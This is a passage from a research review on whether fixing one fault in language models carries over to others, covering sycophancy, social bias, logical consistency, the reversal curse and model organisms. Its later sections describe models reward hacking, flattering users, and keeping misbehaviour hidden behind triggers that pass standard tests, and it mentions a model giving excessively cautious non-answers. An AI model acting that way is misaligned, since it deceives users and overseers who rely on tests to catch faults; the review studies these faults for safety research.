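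This is much better evidence of negative transfer than the disputed 0.87, because it recurs across models and datasets and the harm is clear. But the conflict isn't inevitable. After training to resist pressure, the same Llama model gave in 41.9 points less often on questions about obscure people and things, and corrected its mistakes 9.6 points more often. When Ma and colleagues trained it on both kinds of example for the fact-checking dataset, it gave in 26.4 points less often and updated no less often. However, training on both failed to improve both behaviours in seven of the 16 combinations.

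A model can in principle learn both corrections, since they apply in different circumstances. They conflict when training teaches a cruder rule, such as never changing an answer. If every training example rewards keeping the first answer, nothing in those examples teaches the model when evidence should change it. Gupta and colleagues found a similar effect with BCT, which made models ignore correct suggestions as well as wrong ones.

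Other work on sycophancy supports the same conclusion. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), a user gave models the right answer to questions the models had got wrong, but added "I am not sure". Models fine-tuned on anti-sycophancy data accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. Models trained with the paper's reinforcement learning method accepted 64.8% to 79.6%, while still resisting sycophancy well.

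*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often models adopt a position endorsed by a user with how often they adopt one endorsed by a source described as reliable. The two rates moved together across models, and also when the researchers tried to reduce sycophancy without training. Models became less responsive to the reliable source even when the researchers used instructions that mentioned only the user.

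*Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the measured trade-off depends on how much a model may write before it answers. When a model has room to reason, even an objection that contains no information can prompt it to correct its own mistake. A test that allows only short answers may therefore understate how well models tell good objections from bad ones.

### Social bias

The largest experiment of this kind concerns stereotypes. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tried to reduce bias about gender, race, religion and profession one at a time, and measured all four each time. It applied four techniques other than ordinary fine-tuning to ten models of up to 7 billion parameters, in 160 experiments. One technique edited part of the model's weights, one added an instruction to the prompt, and two removed a pattern associated with the bias from the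 model's internal states.

The targeted score improved significantly in only 20.6% of the experiments. The scores for other biases worsened significantly in 31.5% of the cross-tests. But these scores combine bias with coherence:

$$\text{score} = L \times \frac{\min(S,\, 100 - S)}{50}$$

*L* is the percentage of examples in which the model prefers a relevant sentence to an unrelated one. *S* is the percentage in which it prefers a stereotype to its opposite, so 50 is ideal. Suppose a model starts with *L* = 90 and *S* = 60, which gives a score of 72. If a technique lowers *S* to 55 but lowers *L* to 75, the score falls to 67.5, even though the model has become less biased.

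Much of the reported harm may therefore be a general loss of coherence. On average, techniques aimed at bias about professions lowered the professions score by 3.16 points, and techniques aimed at race lowered it by 3.20, which fits this explanation. In some experiments, Chand and colleagues found that one stereotype score improved while another got worse. However, the religion test had only 78 examples, so a single changed answer moves its stereotype score by 1.3 points.

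The result also depends on the technique. The procedures that Raj and colleagues adapted from psychology had the opposite effect and reduced bias on unseen dimensions too. Teaching a model a procedure may carry over better than removing a pattern tied to one group, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show this.

The way developers train models could also cause one bias to replace another. Many use a reward model, which scores responses in place of human raters. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several superficial features at once, including length, agreement with the user and a confident tone. If a developer stops the reward model from favouring long answers, the model in training can still earn a high score by agreeing more or sounding more confident. Correcting the length bias could then make sycophancy worse, even though shorter answers need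 not be more agreeable.

Apparent transfer can mislead as much as apparent harm. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied four families of bias, including errors of judgement such as anchoring and a preference for whichever option comes first. For each family, they found a direction in the model's internal states associated with the bias and subtracted it while the model ran. This lowered the bias score by an average of 0.14 for the same family and 0.13 for the others, which looks like almost complete transfer. But subtracting a random direction also reduced bias, and the directions they had found did only 1.6% better. Most of the benefit apparently came from disturbing the model in any direction. Without the random directions for comparison, the four families would have appeared to share a cause.

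## Correcting contradictions in logic, facts and probability

A model can contradict itself even when nothing in the prompt misleads it. It may give probabilities that cannot all be right, correctly answer that A is B but fail to answer that B is A, or change its answer when a question is reworded with two negatives that cancel out. Training a model to resist misleading cues seems to do little to fix these faults, since GPT-3.5 was no more consistent across rewordings after such training (BCT). Researchers have therefore tried to correct them directly, either by adjusting a model's answers or by changing its weights.

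The clearest negative result on transfer came from Paleka and colleagues, who adjusted a forecaster's answers to follow one rule of probability and then checked whether the answers broke other rules less often.

### Ten checks and a way to score them

For each check, the forecaster receives a few related questions and answers them separately. Its probabilities must satisfy a rule. In the table, P, Q and R are events, and p is the probability the forecaster gives.

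| Check | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negation | p(P) + p(not P) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | p(P) = p(P in other words) |
| Consequence | p(P) ≤ p(Q), if P implies Q |
| And | p(P and Q) is no higher than p(P) or p(Q), and no lower than p(P) + p(Q) − 1 |
| Or | p(P or Q) is no lower than p(P) or p(Q), and no higher than p(P) + p(Q) |
| And-or | p(P) + p(Q) = p(P or Q) + p(P and Q) |
| But | p(P or Q) = p(P) + p(Q but not P) |
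| Conditional | p(P) × p(Q if P) = p(P and Q) |
| Chained conditional | p(P) × p(Q if P) × p(R if P and Q) = p(P and Q and R) |
| Expected evidence | p(P) = p(P if Q) × p(Q) + p(P if not Q) × p(not Q) |

To compare violations of the ten rules, such as the negation and conditional rules, Paleka and colleagues use the profit that a trader could make from each contradiction. They treat the forecaster's probabilities as prices in a betting market. A trader who moves the price of an event from *a* to *b* earns ln(*b*/*a*) if the event happens and ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)) if it doesn't. When the prices contradict each other, the trader can move them to consistent values and profit whatever happens. The arbitrage measure is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee.

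Suppose that the forecaster gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. The trader's best move is to lower the first price to about 0.4495 and the second to about 0.5505, which add up to one. If the event happens, the trader earns

$$\ln\frac{0.4495}{0.5} + \ln\frac{1-0.5505}{1-0.6} \approx -0.106 + 0.117 \approx 0.01$$

If it doesn't happen, the trader earns

$$\ln\frac{1-0.4495}{1-0.5} + \ln\frac{0.5505}{0.6} \approx 0.096 - 0.086 \approx 0.01$$

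The violation is therefore about 0.01, the threshold at which Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed. For any forecasts *a* for an event and *b* for its negation, the violation is

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right)$$

This gives more weight to errors near certainty. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of one by 0.1, but their violation is about 0.057. The second forecast implies odds of 99 to 1 that the event happens, while the first implies odds of about 8 to 1.

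The trader's prices also serve as corrected forecasts. In the example, the consistent forecasts closest to the original pair in this sense are about 45% and 55%.

### Correcting forecasts without training

Paleka and colleagues built a program called ArbitrageForecaster around this correction. To apply the negation rule, it works in three steps:

1. It takes a forecasting question and has a language model write the question's negation.
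2. It asks a base model, GPT-4o mini, for the probability of each.
3. It calculates the consistent pair of probabilities and returns the one for the original question.

If GPT-4o mini answered 50% and 60%, the program would return 45%. GPT-4o mini's weights don't change, so it doesn't learn from the corrections.

The program's answers can still break the rule it applies. Suppose the base model gives a probability of 0.5 for a question, 0.6 for a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 for a paraphrase of the paraphrase. When asked the first question, the program corrects the answer against the second and returns about 0.55. When asked the second question, it corrects the answer against the third and returns about 0.65, so the two answers still differ. Repeating the procedure on its own output brings them closer together.

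The table shows the average violation on questions drawn from news articles, before correction and after four rounds with each of three rules. The last row gives the Brier score, which is lower for more accurate forecasts.

| Check | Before | Negation rule | Paraphrase rule | Expected evidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
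| Expected evidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| Consequence | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Or | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| And | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| And-or | 0.017 | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| But | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.035 |
| Conditional | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.040 |
| Chained conditional | 0.084 | 0.136 | 0.079 | 0.044 |
| All ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
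| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

Each correction reduced violations of its own rule. But applying the negation rule alone worsened five of the nine held-out checks, raised the overall violation by about half and made the forecasts less accurate. The program compares each question only with its negation, so the forecast for "P and Q" can still exceed the forecast for P. Applying the negation and paraphrase rules together reduced violations of both, but left the overall violation almost unchanged at 0.031.

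Paleka and colleagues fairly conclude that correcting violations of one rule doesn't reliably reduce violations of the others or make the forecasts more accurate. But correcting for the expected evidence rule lowered the average violation on all nine held-out checks and cut the overall figure by more than 40%. They had predicted that this rule would bring a broad improvement because it makes the program take other relevant events into account. The improvement may also have come from blending each forecast with several others, which would smooth out random errors whether or not the rule mattered. Comparing the method with plain averaging would help to separate the two explanations.

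The experiments covered only a few combinations of rules because the method is expensive. Applying all ten rules takes 49 calls to a model for each question. Four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question, even with a cheap model.

### Which checks track accuracy

A forecaster can pass many of these checks without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to every question satisfies three of them:

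- **Negation:** 0.5 + 0.5 = 1
- **Paraphrase:** 0.5 = 0.5
- **Expected evidence:** 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

By the rules in the first table, it also passes the consequence, "and", "or" and "and-or" checks. It fails only three checks. The conditional check would require 0.5 × 0.5 to equal 0.5, the chained conditional check fails in the same way, and the "but" check would require 0.5 to equal 1.

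Two of those three also track accuracy most closely. Paleka and colleagues measured how strongly each kind of violation correlated with a worse Brier score across forecasters built from several language models. For the conditional check, the correlation was 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the chained conditional check, it was 0.78 and 0.75. For the negation check, it was 0.60 on the market questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters that broke the rule more tended to be slightly more accurate. For expected evidence, it was 0.20 and −0.11.

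These correlations don't show that enforcing the conditional rule would improve forecasts, because there were few forecasters and stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. They do suggest that training a model only on negations could make it much more consistent without making it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues propose drawing rules at random during training, though they did not train a model this way. They expect that it is hard for a model to satisfy many rules at once without a coherent picture of the world.

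### The reversal curse

Changing a model's weights might do more, since the model could learn the principle behind a correction. The best-studied test of this concerns facts rather than probabilities. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often could not answer questions that required "B is A".

"The Reversal Curse" tested GPT-3 models fine-tuned on invented facts about invented people. Some of the facts put the description first, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". The largest model answered 96.7% of questions correctly when they gave the description and asked for the name, but only 0.1% when they gave the name and asked for the description. Facts with the name first produced the same pattern, with 50.0% accuracy in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse. When asked for the name in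 reverse, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

The training data included a third group of facts, which appeared in both orders in separate documents. Berglund and colleagues hoped these would teach the model that such facts are reversible, but the other facts remained as hard to reverse as before. Paraphrases, larger models and a dataset more than ten times as large didn't help either.

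They also found signs of the problem in facts that models had learned before any fine-tuning. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but not Tom Cruise as her son. Failing to name the son is a gap in knowledge, and it becomes a contradiction only if the model names somebody else.

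Models easily reverse a fact that appears in the prompt but fail when they have to retrieve it from their weights, so a lack of logical ability doesn't explain the failure.

Not every statement should be reversed. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that simply swapping A and B in a statement may test "inappropriate over-reversal". For example, every eagle is a bird, but a model that infers that every bird is an eagle has learned the wrong rule.

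### Remedies that supply the missing direction

Several remedies train the model on the reverse order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) changed the training objective instead, which raised a Llama model's accuracy on one reversal task by about 70 percentage points.

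In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined what one such remedy, masking, teaches a model. In masking, a model sees a sentence with some words hidden and learns to fill them in. The training data included most facts in both directions but the test facts only in the forward direction. Models trained in the ordinary way reversed almost none of the test facts correctly. With masking, BERT-Large, an older model designed to fill in gaps, got 86.4% right on facts about invented celebrities. Gemma 3 4B got 45.0% right with a version of masking adapted to chatbots.

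These results are weaker evidence of success on held-out facts than they appear, because masking can hide the first name in a sentence as well as the second. A model that has to fill in the first name is already being trained on the reverse question. When Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid the first name, accuracy on reversed questions fell to 0% on every dataset where they could run the test.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for signs that the models had come to store each fact in a form that works in both directions. In both models, the internal state for a fact was far from the state for its reverse. A simple classifier could not reliably tell the step from a fact to its reverse apart from the step to certain other facts. They conclude that the models probably stored the two directions as separate entries, although a more complicated link between them remains possible. If so, these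 remedies add a second entry for each fact without fixing the cause of the problem.

### Whether reversed facts teach reversal

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that sees many facts in both directions learns that facts of that kind are reversible and applies this to a new one. Small models trained from scratch on 20,000 facts about 1,000 made-up entities, together with the reversed versions of 19,800 of those facts, scored close to zero on the 200 held-out reversals.

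The models had the abilities they needed to answer reversed questions, since they could recall the facts in the forward direction and reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt. When Lampinen's team added a document containing the relevant fact to the prompt, the models answered the held-out reversals very well. This worked only because some training documents had shown a fact next to its reverse. Without such training documents, accuracy was about 12% even with the relevant fact in the prompt.

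Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, help explain the failure by separating the meaning of a relation from the order of the names. Suppose a model has read "A is the father of B". To answer "Who is the son of A?", it must understand that "son" is the inverse of "father", but it still goes from A to B, as in the training text. Small models trained from scratch answered such questions correctly more than 95% of the time under the best conditions, even though the inverse fact was missing from their training data. Their performance dropped sharply when they were given B and had to name A. The models had evidently learned what the relation meant but could not retrieve the names in the other order.

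This knowledge carried over to new people much better when the training text was more varied. Zhu and colleagues gave models a fact about people who had never appeared in training and had them complete the inverse. With 10,000 training samples in both cases, accuracy was 13.5% when each set of facts appeared in one version of the text and 95.0% when it appeared in ten. Chua and colleagues found the same with biasing cues, where using a single wording removed most of the transfer.

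Two results suggest that teaching a model to reverse some facts can help it reverse others that it has learned in only one direction. In a preliminary experiment, *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) had a small model memorize 100 pairs of mothers and children, with a meaningless symbol between the names. It then taught the model to give the mother's name from the child's for 50 of the pairs and tested it on the other 50. The model did better on the untaught pairs when it had memorized all 100 more thoroughly. Perhaps a model has to learn a fact thoroughly before it can use it in a new way, in which case the order of training would also matter.

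Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the other result in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to training data that stated facts in only one direction. Although these sentences carry no information about who is married to whom, a model with a billion parameters went from reversing almost no facts correctly to reversing 50% correctly.

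A simplified case with one couple shows why this might work. Let the columns of a matrix stand for the name in the question (Alice, then Bob), the rows for the name in the answer, and each entry for the strength of the association. "Alice's husband is Bob" sets the lower left entry to 1, and the two identity sentences set the diagonal to 1:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The unknown *x* is how strongly Bob brings up Alice. Ma and colleagues show that in a very simple model, training tends towards the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, which is a measure of complexity. For *x* between 0 and 1, the norm of this matrix is

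$$\sqrt{4 + (1-x)^2}$$

This is smallest when *x* = 1, so the simplest solution includes the reversed fact. Without the identity sentences, the diagonal entries can be 0. The norm is then 1 + *x*, which is smallest when *x* = 0, so the model learns nothing about the reverse.

The full proof assumes that a model represents opposite relations, such as "husband" and "wife", as exact opposites, and it requires an identity sentence for every name. This is still better evidence of transfer than the masking results, because the model is never trained to produce Alice from Bob.

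### Training on implied facts

A developer can also have a model work out what its training data implies and then train it on the conclusions. Akyürek and colleagues proposed a version of this, called deductive closure training, in 2024. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues tested a closely related method on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

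They used Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities and new datasets with nonsense words, so that the model could not already know the answers. For example, the model should conclude from "femp are more dangerous than glon" that glon are less dangerous than femp. The held-out questions covered reversals and syllogisms, which combine two facts to reach a third.

On the celebrity facts, ordinary fine-tuning again produced almost no correct reversals, although some of the training facts appeared in both orders. When the researchers put the whole dataset in the prompt instead, the model answered nearly all the reversed questions correctly. They then had a language model write out inferences from the training sentences and added these to the fine-tuning data. With this addition, fine-tuning worked about as well as putting the dataset in the prompt.

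The original data contained no reversals, but the prompt for generating inferences included examples of them, so the added data probably contained many of the test answers. The method takes conclusions that a model can already draw from a prompt and stores them in its weights one at a time. This is useful, but it doesn't show that a model trained on some conclusions will draw others by itself.

The prompt and the added inferences also produced only small gains when the training data gave the model little information. In one test, the data gave a single fact about a category, such as which larger group it belonged to, and the questions covered everything that followed from that fact.

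Fine-tuning alone did somewhat better when the facts formed a connected system. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, and that association can lead it to "eagles are a type of bird" without reversing the first statement. An apparent gain in logic can therefore come from association. Lampinen and colleagues found the same in models they trained from scratch, which did fairly well on reversals when related facts offered strong hints and worse when the researchers removed them.

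### Agreement between answers and verdicts

A model can also reject its own answers. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ChatGPT answering 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but replying "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. The researchers had models produce answers and judge them, kept the cases where the answer and verdict agreed, and fine-tuned the models on those cases. In Alpaca-30B, an early open model, agreement rose from 60% to 93%.

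Li and colleagues held out whole tasks and found that the gain extended to them. For example, training on rewriting text in a positive style also improved agreement when the model rewrote text to be humorous. The fault was the same in each task, so this result doesn't show whether a model that accepts its own answers also gives more coherent probabilities or reverses facts more reliably.

### Training against changes of wording

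Training a model directly on rewordings of a question can make its answers more consistent across them. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, put each question to a small model in 4 to 15 wordings. If more than half of the wordings produced the same answer, they trained the model to give that answer to all of them. Where the model gave a different answer or was less confident, they also moved its probabilities towards those it gave on wordings where it was confident. The method uses no answer key and skips questions without a majority answer.

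They measured agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen wordings of a question produce the same answer. If seven of ten wordings produce "yes" and three produce "no", this is

$$\frac{7 \times 6 + 3 \times 2}{10 \times 9} \approx 0.53$$

Across 11 sets of questions, training raised the average agreement of Qwen2.5-3B by 11.6 percentage points and its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 8.9 points. Training on the majority answer alone improved agreement by as much, so the more complicated part of the method seems to have added little.

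Hejabi and colleagues tested transfer in two ways. First, they trained the model on one set of questions and tested it on others, which gave 80 combinations. Agreement rose in 64 of them, and the average gain across all 80 was 7.5 points. Second, they trained on some wordings and tested on others left out of training. Agreement also rose in this test, usually by more when training included more wordings.

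So the correction carried over to new wordings and tasks, but all the tests measured the same fault and used multiple-choice or similar questions. The main comparisons, with the untrained model and an older consistency method, do not control for the effect of fine-tuning itself, so part of the gain may come from practice with the type of question.

Majority answers can also be wrong, and training then makes the model give the same wrong answer more consistently. This method worked worst on the datasets where the original model was least accurate. On one dataset about word meanings, agreement rose from 85.0% to 87.0%, while the F1 score fell from 11.5 to 10.0.

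### Logically equivalent questions

Stronger models cope well with simple rewording but still have trouble with some changes that preserve the logic of a question. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 families of five questions each. One family starts with the statements that if it is raining, the ground is wet, and that it is raining. The base question is whether the ground is wet. The other versions include:

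- **Contrapositive:** the rule becomes "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining".
- **Double negation:** the question becomes "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?"
- **Negation flip:** the question becomes "Is the ground not wet?", so the right answer changes to no.
- **Passive voice:** the question becomes "Is the ground made wet?"

A model counts as consistent on a family only if it answers all five questions correctly. The table shows the results with the models' optional reasoning switched off, unless stated otherwise.

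| Model | Base questions correct | Families consistent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini (a reasoning model) | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Five questions give a model more chances to slip than one. If GPT-5.4 had answered each version correctly 98.9% of the time, with errors falling at random, it would have been consistent on about 95% of families. The rest of the gap comes from versions that are harder for it. It was consistent on only half of the families about nested negation. These include questions that put three negatives in front of a simple claim, such as that cats are mammals. (The right answer to that one is no.)

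Switching on reasoning, though not a form of training against inconsistency, shows that a broad change can reduce one kind of contradiction and increase another. Consistency rose from 50% to 94% on nested negation and from 84% to 98% on conditional fallacies, but fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some". The gains and losses cancelled out, so overall consistency stayed at 86.6%. Excluding the questions about "all" and "some", it rose from 85.7% to 97.7%.

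Asking the models to think step by step, without switching on their built-in reasoning, made almost no difference. Gu and Chen ran all the models in April 2026, so their results may not hold for later models.

The drop on "all" and "some" came from excessive caution. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions of this kind, and Gu and Chen marked them all wrong. Some of these answers may be defensible if the questions involved inferring "some" from "all". In modern logic, "all unicorns have horns" can be true when there are no unicorns, so it doesn't follow that some unicorns have horns. But GPT-5.4 gave this answer to 38 of the 50 double negations and only 24 of the 50 base questions, so in at least 14 families it treated two equivalent questions differently, whichever view of logic is right.

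## Experiments on models given a known fault

The faults in the previous experiments arose in ordinary training, so researchers could measure them but didn't know exactly how the models had acquired them. Researchers can avoid this problem by deliberately training a model to misbehave in a known way. Such a model is called a model organism, a term borrowed from biology, where it refers to species such as fruit flies. Because the researchers know which fault they trained into the model, they can check whether a remedy removes it, strengthens it, or only hides it from the usual tests.

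### Four faults and seven methods

Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, used model organisms to test consistency training, which makes a model behave alike on related inputs and usually takes its targets from the model's own answers. They made 108 of them from seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each had one of four faults:

- **Reward hacking** means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The model learned tricks such as writing code that returns the expected test results without solving the problem.
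- **Emergent misalignment** is broad misbehaviour learned from narrow data. The model learned to give risky financial advice and then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions as well.
- **Sycophancy** came from about 20 arithmetic examples in which a user proposes the right answer and the model confirms it. The model then confirmed wrong answers too.
- **Spurious correlation** means relying on an accidental pattern. In the training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance were always positive, so the model came to treat the topic as a sign of a good review.

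The seven methods included BCT, which trains on responses, and ACT, which trains on internal states. In the other five, the model produced its own training answers, which were usually selected or improved before training. One method sampled three answers and kept the one with the highest probability under the model. Another had the model revise a draft. As a control, Africa and Mani fine-tuned models on a single answer to each prompt, without selection or revision. They count 602 runs, but their tables add up to 682.

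The table shows how often the models misbehaved before consistency training, on average, and by how many percentage points each approach changed that rate.

| Fault | Before | Self-training control | Other five methods | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −7.1 | −9.1 | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −0.8 | −1.8 | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | +1.2 | −0.3 | −13.2 | +9.5 |
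| Sycophancy | 77.6% | −0.7 | +4.2 | +10.0 | +18.8 |

BCT and ACT each greatly reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment in at least 19 of 20 runs. ACT made sycophancy worse on average and reduced it in only two of 20 runs. BCT also increased sycophancy on average, but reduced it in seven of 20 runs, so the increase could be due to chance. Neither method had a reliable effect on spurious correlations.

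These large effects may partly reflect damage to the models. On a general-knowledge test where guessing scores 25%, models averaged 25.7% after BCT and 28.2% after ACT. Models trained with the other five methods averaged about 52% in the same table, although another table implies about 33%. A model that can barely answer questions may also be unable to carry out a reward hack. On the coding tasks, the grader had a separate category for failed attempts, so a model could lower its cheating score by writing broken code. For sycophancy, the grader had to classify every response, even a confused one, as either agreeing with the user or correcting them, which could have raised the sycophancy rate.

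The result for emergent misalignment is less exposed to this problem, because Africa and Mani excluded incoherent answers from that test.

### Why sycophancy might increase

Africa and Mani attribute the increase to the training targets, which come from the model itself. If the model is already sycophantic, many of the targets will be too, and training on them will reinforce the sycophancy.

Two details in the paper fit this explanation poorly. The self-training control also used the model's own answers, yet it left sycophancy almost unchanged. In the paper's example of a BCT prompt, the question that supplies the target asks only for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and it contains no user's answer for the model to agree with. The explanation would work for that prompt only if the model had learned to express approval regardless of what the question said.

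Another possible cause is the way some methods choose among several answers. Africa and Mani prove a theorem about this. Keeping the highest-scoring answer increases misbehaviour if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be bad, and reduces it if they are less likely to be bad. The effect grows with the number of candidates. Suppose that half of a model's answers are sycophantic, and that these always score higher than the honest ones. The best of three answers will then be honest only if all three are, so the share of sycophantic answers rises to

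$$1 - 0.5^3 = 87.5\%$$

The share would fall to 12.5% if sycophantic answers always scored lower, and would stay at 50% if scores were unrelated to sycophancy.

The data mostly resembled this last case. The rate of misbehaviour usually differed by less than 10 percentage points between low-scoring and high-scoring answers. In a test on reward hacking, using a single candidate also worked about as well as choosing from up to 16. Africa and Mani conclude that most of the effects come from a distribution shift, meaning that the training answers as a group differ from what the model would normally write, whichever candidate is chosen.

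The self-training control supports this explanation for reward hacking and emergent misalignment, since it reduced both without any selection. But the explanation is incomplete, because BCT and one of the other methods reduced reward hacking significantly more than the control did.

Sycophancy, by contrast, fell by an average of 0.7 points in the control and rose by an average of 4.2 points across the five methods, which suggests that choosing or revising answers did contribute to the increase. But only one of the five methods differed significantly from the control. Scores also had little relation to sycophancy, so the theorem doesn't explain how selection would have increased it. The cause of the increase is therefore unclear.

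Africa and Mani also propose that consistency training strengthens faults that look similar across prompts and weakens those that vary. Sycophantic answers tended to follow a fixed pattern of praise, while reward hacks took many forms. In ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, the five methods increased reward hacking every time, by an average of 23.0 points. The researchers suggest that larger models hack more coherently, which would make the fault more stable. This explanation fits their proposal, but they offered it after seeing the result. In the same ten-run test, the methods reduced emergent misalignment every time, by an average of 22.2 points, so tests on small models may not predict what happens in large ones.

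### Base models and instruction-tuned models

The five methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B, a base model (one not trained to follow instructions). In the instruction-tuned version, the average change was −0.2 points. Africa and Mani conclude that ordinary post-training, which includes learning from human feedback, strongly protects against this effect.

That conclusion is based on a single pair of models. Across the five smaller models, the average increase was about 4 points. If one rose by 19.8 points and another hardly changed, the other three must have averaged less than one point. Judging by their names, two of those three were also base models. Instruction tuning may still protect a model, but base models evidently don't all react as Llama did.

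### Why other studies found less sycophancy

BCT made models less sycophantic in experiments by Chua's and Irpan's teams, and ACT did the same in Irpan's. Africa and Mani reply that those studies started with ordinary chatbots, which usually answer well when the prompt doesn't suggest an answer, so the training carried that good behaviour over to prompts that do. Their own models were already generally sycophantic, so the training had less good behaviour to carry over.

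Results from Gautam and colleagues support the part of the claim about ordinary chatbots. They trained five instruction-tuned models to resist suggested answers and measured the biased reasoning rate before and after training. The table shows their results on held-out questions.

| Model | Before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.6% | 41.8% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.7% | 17.7% | 0.6% |
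| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3% | 12.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25.2% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.9% | 33.1% | 1.1% |

ACT nearly eliminated the bias in all five models, whereas BCT helped less and slightly increased it in one. The models also kept their accuracy on general-knowledge questions, unlike Africa and Mani's models. That difference matters as much as the starting point, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't isolate the effect of an existing fault.

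Even the gains from ACT were narrow. On a separate test, where users state their opinions before asking a question, a model with no sycophancy would agree with them 50% of the time. The models agreed 88% to 94% of the time before training and still agreed 74% to 88% of the time afterwards.

Studies of test-time reinforcement learning also suggest that training on a model's own answers strengthens whatever is already common. In this method, a model answers a question several times and is rewarded for matching the majority answer. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this made a model safer when it mostly refused harmful requests, and more harmful when it mostly complied. In mathematics, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes some drops in performance to repeatedly rewarding a wrong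 majority answer. Both effects occurred without an implanted fault.

In practice, the benefit of consistency training depends on how the model behaves in the situation that supplies the training targets. Training on its answers to prompts without a cue can make it more honest on prompts with one, but only if those answers aren't already wrong or flattering.

### Faults that return with a trigger

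A fault that disappears from tests may reappear in other circumstances. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for this in models with emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They then tried to repair it by fine-tuning it on up to 10,000 ordinary, helpful conversations.

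After the largest repair, the model gave almost no harmful answers to standard test questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" When the prompt also asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the original training data, the rate was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%, or around 10 answers in 2,400. The repair had removed most of the fault even in that setting, but a test without the Python format would have missed what remained.

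The effect was much larger when the researchers mixed good and bad examples in a single round of training. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversations gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% of the same questions in the Python format. In a similar experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It then gave harmful answers to 8.7% of messages from a user bored on a fishing trip, and to none from a user bored on a road trip.

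These figures show how a model can pass a test and keep the fault. It can match all its training data by misbehaving only when the prompt looks like the bad examples. This is also an inconsistency, because the format of an answer shouldn't determine whether its advice is harmful. The figures don't show that a correction failed, since mixing is a way to prevent a fault rather than correct one.

The same thing can happen without an artificial fault. Dubiński and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Anthropic in which models learned to reward hack during a realistic training process and became misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat-style prompts eliminated the misalignment in chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

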